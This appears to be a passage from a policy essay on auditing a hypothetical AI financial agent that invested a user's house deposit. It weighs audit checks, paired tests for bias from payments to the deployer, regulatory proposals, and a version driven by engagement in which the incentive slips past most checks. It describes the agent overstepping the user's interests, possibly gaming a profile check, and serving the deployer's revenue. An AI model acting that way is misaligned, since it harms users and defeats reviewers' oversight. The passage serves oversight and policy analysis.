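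| Weigh cost and alternatives | The options the agent compared and their costs | Fail: it chose the dearer of two similar funds | Before |
| Avoid excessive activity | All its transfers over several months | Pass: it made only one | Only over time, unless he sets a limit |
| Address the conflict of interest | The fund contract, the agent's instructions and tests without the payment | Fail, unless the deployer has dealt with the conflict | Before for the payment, and in tests for its influence |
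| Record the reasons | The explanation, and a log that the software made | Pass, if both exist | Before if he sees the explanation, otherwise after |

The check on the customer profile is the most useful because it can stop the transfer without anyone finding the email. The deployer's software could block any large investment until the user had confirmed when he would need the money. Reading every email would be worse, since it would expose much more of his private life and could miss a purchase he had arranged by phone. The date he gave would probably also be more reliable than the risk ratings in the retest audit, because people can report a date more easily than their attitude to risk.

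The software would have to record who supplied each fact. If the check required only a completed profile, the agent could enter "long-term investor" based on the same articles and pass.

Checking whether the fund suits him is harder. According to the agent's own profile, he wants growth and has no plans for the money, so the fund looks reasonable. A reviewer who knows about the deposit can see that it was a bad choice. If the fund grows at 6% a year, he gains $300 in four months, before charges, compared with $200 from a savings account at 4%. He has risked his house deposit for an extra $100, and a 20% fall in the market would cost him $3,000.

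Part of this check can still be done before the transfer, which would leave him with $3,000. If his bank records show that he spends $2,500 a month, that would last only about five weeks. A firm could require an agent to ask before reducing a user's cash below, say, three months of spending. This rule concerns risk capacity, so the agent does not have to guess what the user wants.

Comparing the alternatives reveals a smaller problem, which is that the fund the agent chose costs him $25 more over the four months than the cheaper one. If the agent had chosen the cheaper fund, it would have passed this check, but his deposit would have been at just as much risk.

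### Mistake or conflict?

The agent may have misread the man's interests, or the payment may have influenced it. Goodman warns that an honest mistake about a user's wishes can be hard to distinguish from the provider's self-interest. Nobody could tell which happened from this one transfer, because the money would have gone to the same fund either way.

A reviewer could test the agent on 1,000 invented clients, each with $18,000 in cash and an unopened email about a coming expense. The agent would face every client twice, once with the payment to the deployer and once without it. The results might look like this:

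| | With the payment | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients whose cash the agent invests | 310 | 300 |
| Of these, clients it puts in the dearer fund | 280 | 15 |

In this example, the payment has little effect on whether the agent invests but largely determines which fund it chooses. The deployer should remove the payment's influence on the choice of fund and separately stop the agent from investing without asking about plans. If the first row had been 310 and 40, the payment would also have caused most of the unwise investments.

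The company can run this test before it releases the agent, and repeat it after each update. An outsider would need a version of the agent without the payment, which only the company can provide.

### What the proposals would have done for him

The Stanford proposal would probably have required the agent to get his consent before investing the money, and asking him to approve a $15,000 transfer might have prompted him to mention the deposit. FINRA's suggestions would have kept a brokerage's agent away from the trading system. Under Warner's draft bill, the transfer might count as foreseeable harm or a failure of prudent care. But the bill covers agents authorised to act on very large platforms, so an agent that dealt only with a small bank and a small fund company might not be covered.

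The duty of vigor could even make things worse if a company applied it alone. An agent told to advance its user's interests has an obvious reason to do something about $18,000 that earns no interest, but it needs to know what the money is for before it acts.

None of this guarantees that he would get $3,000 back if the market fell. If a broker had recommended the fund, he could have taken the firm to arbitration. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill does not allocate losses between users, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent exceeds its authority. His position is weaker still because he gave the agent permission to manage his savings, so the bank may treat the transfer as authorised.

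### If the deployer earns from daily use

The deployer might instead earn its money from advertisers, with everything else unchanged. The fund pays it nothing, but advertisers pay it 20 cents for each day the man opens the app. He used to open it once a week, which brought in $10.40 a year. Now that most of his savings are in shares, he checks the price every day, which brings in $73. The transfer is therefore worth about $63 a year to the deployer, nearly as much as the payment from the fund.

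If training rewards return visits, the agent may learn that people with investments come back more often than people with savings accounts. The agent has no reason to prefer the more expensive fund, so it chooses the cheaper one.

Several checks now find nothing:

- The cost comparison passes, because the agent chose the cheaper of two similar funds.
- The fund contract contains no payment to disclose.
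- Testing the agent without a fund payment changes nothing, because there is no payment to remove.
- The count of transfers still shows only one.

The checks on the customer profile and on his remaining cash still fail, so either could stop the transfer. A reviewer who later found the email would still see that the fund did not suit him. But all of these checks would make the transfer look like an honest mistake, which the company could fix by adding one question about dates. The agent would then continue to favour investments that bring people back, but only for users who said they did not need the money soon.

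To look for an incentive to bring clients back, a reviewer could offer the agent two choices that suit a client equally well but differ in how often they give her a reason to check her investment. One might be a fund that shows its price every day, and the other a nearly identical fund that reports once a month. If the agent usually chose daily prices without a good reason, the reviewer could ask for the training rewards and release records. Outsiders could run this test, but they would have to guess which features bring people back. The agent might also favour daily prices because users prefer them.

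The proposals differ more in this version of the case. Stanford's rule on disclosing commercial partners would reveal little, although its data rule would require the man's informed consent before the company trained a model on his behaviour. Warner's draft would stop the deployer from using the man's data to target the advertisements, but advertisers could still pay for his daily visits. Consumer Reports' duty of loyalty addresses the incentive directly by requiring a product to put the customer's financial interest ahead of engagement. But the standard is voluntary, and a company that depends on daily visits has little reason to adopt it.
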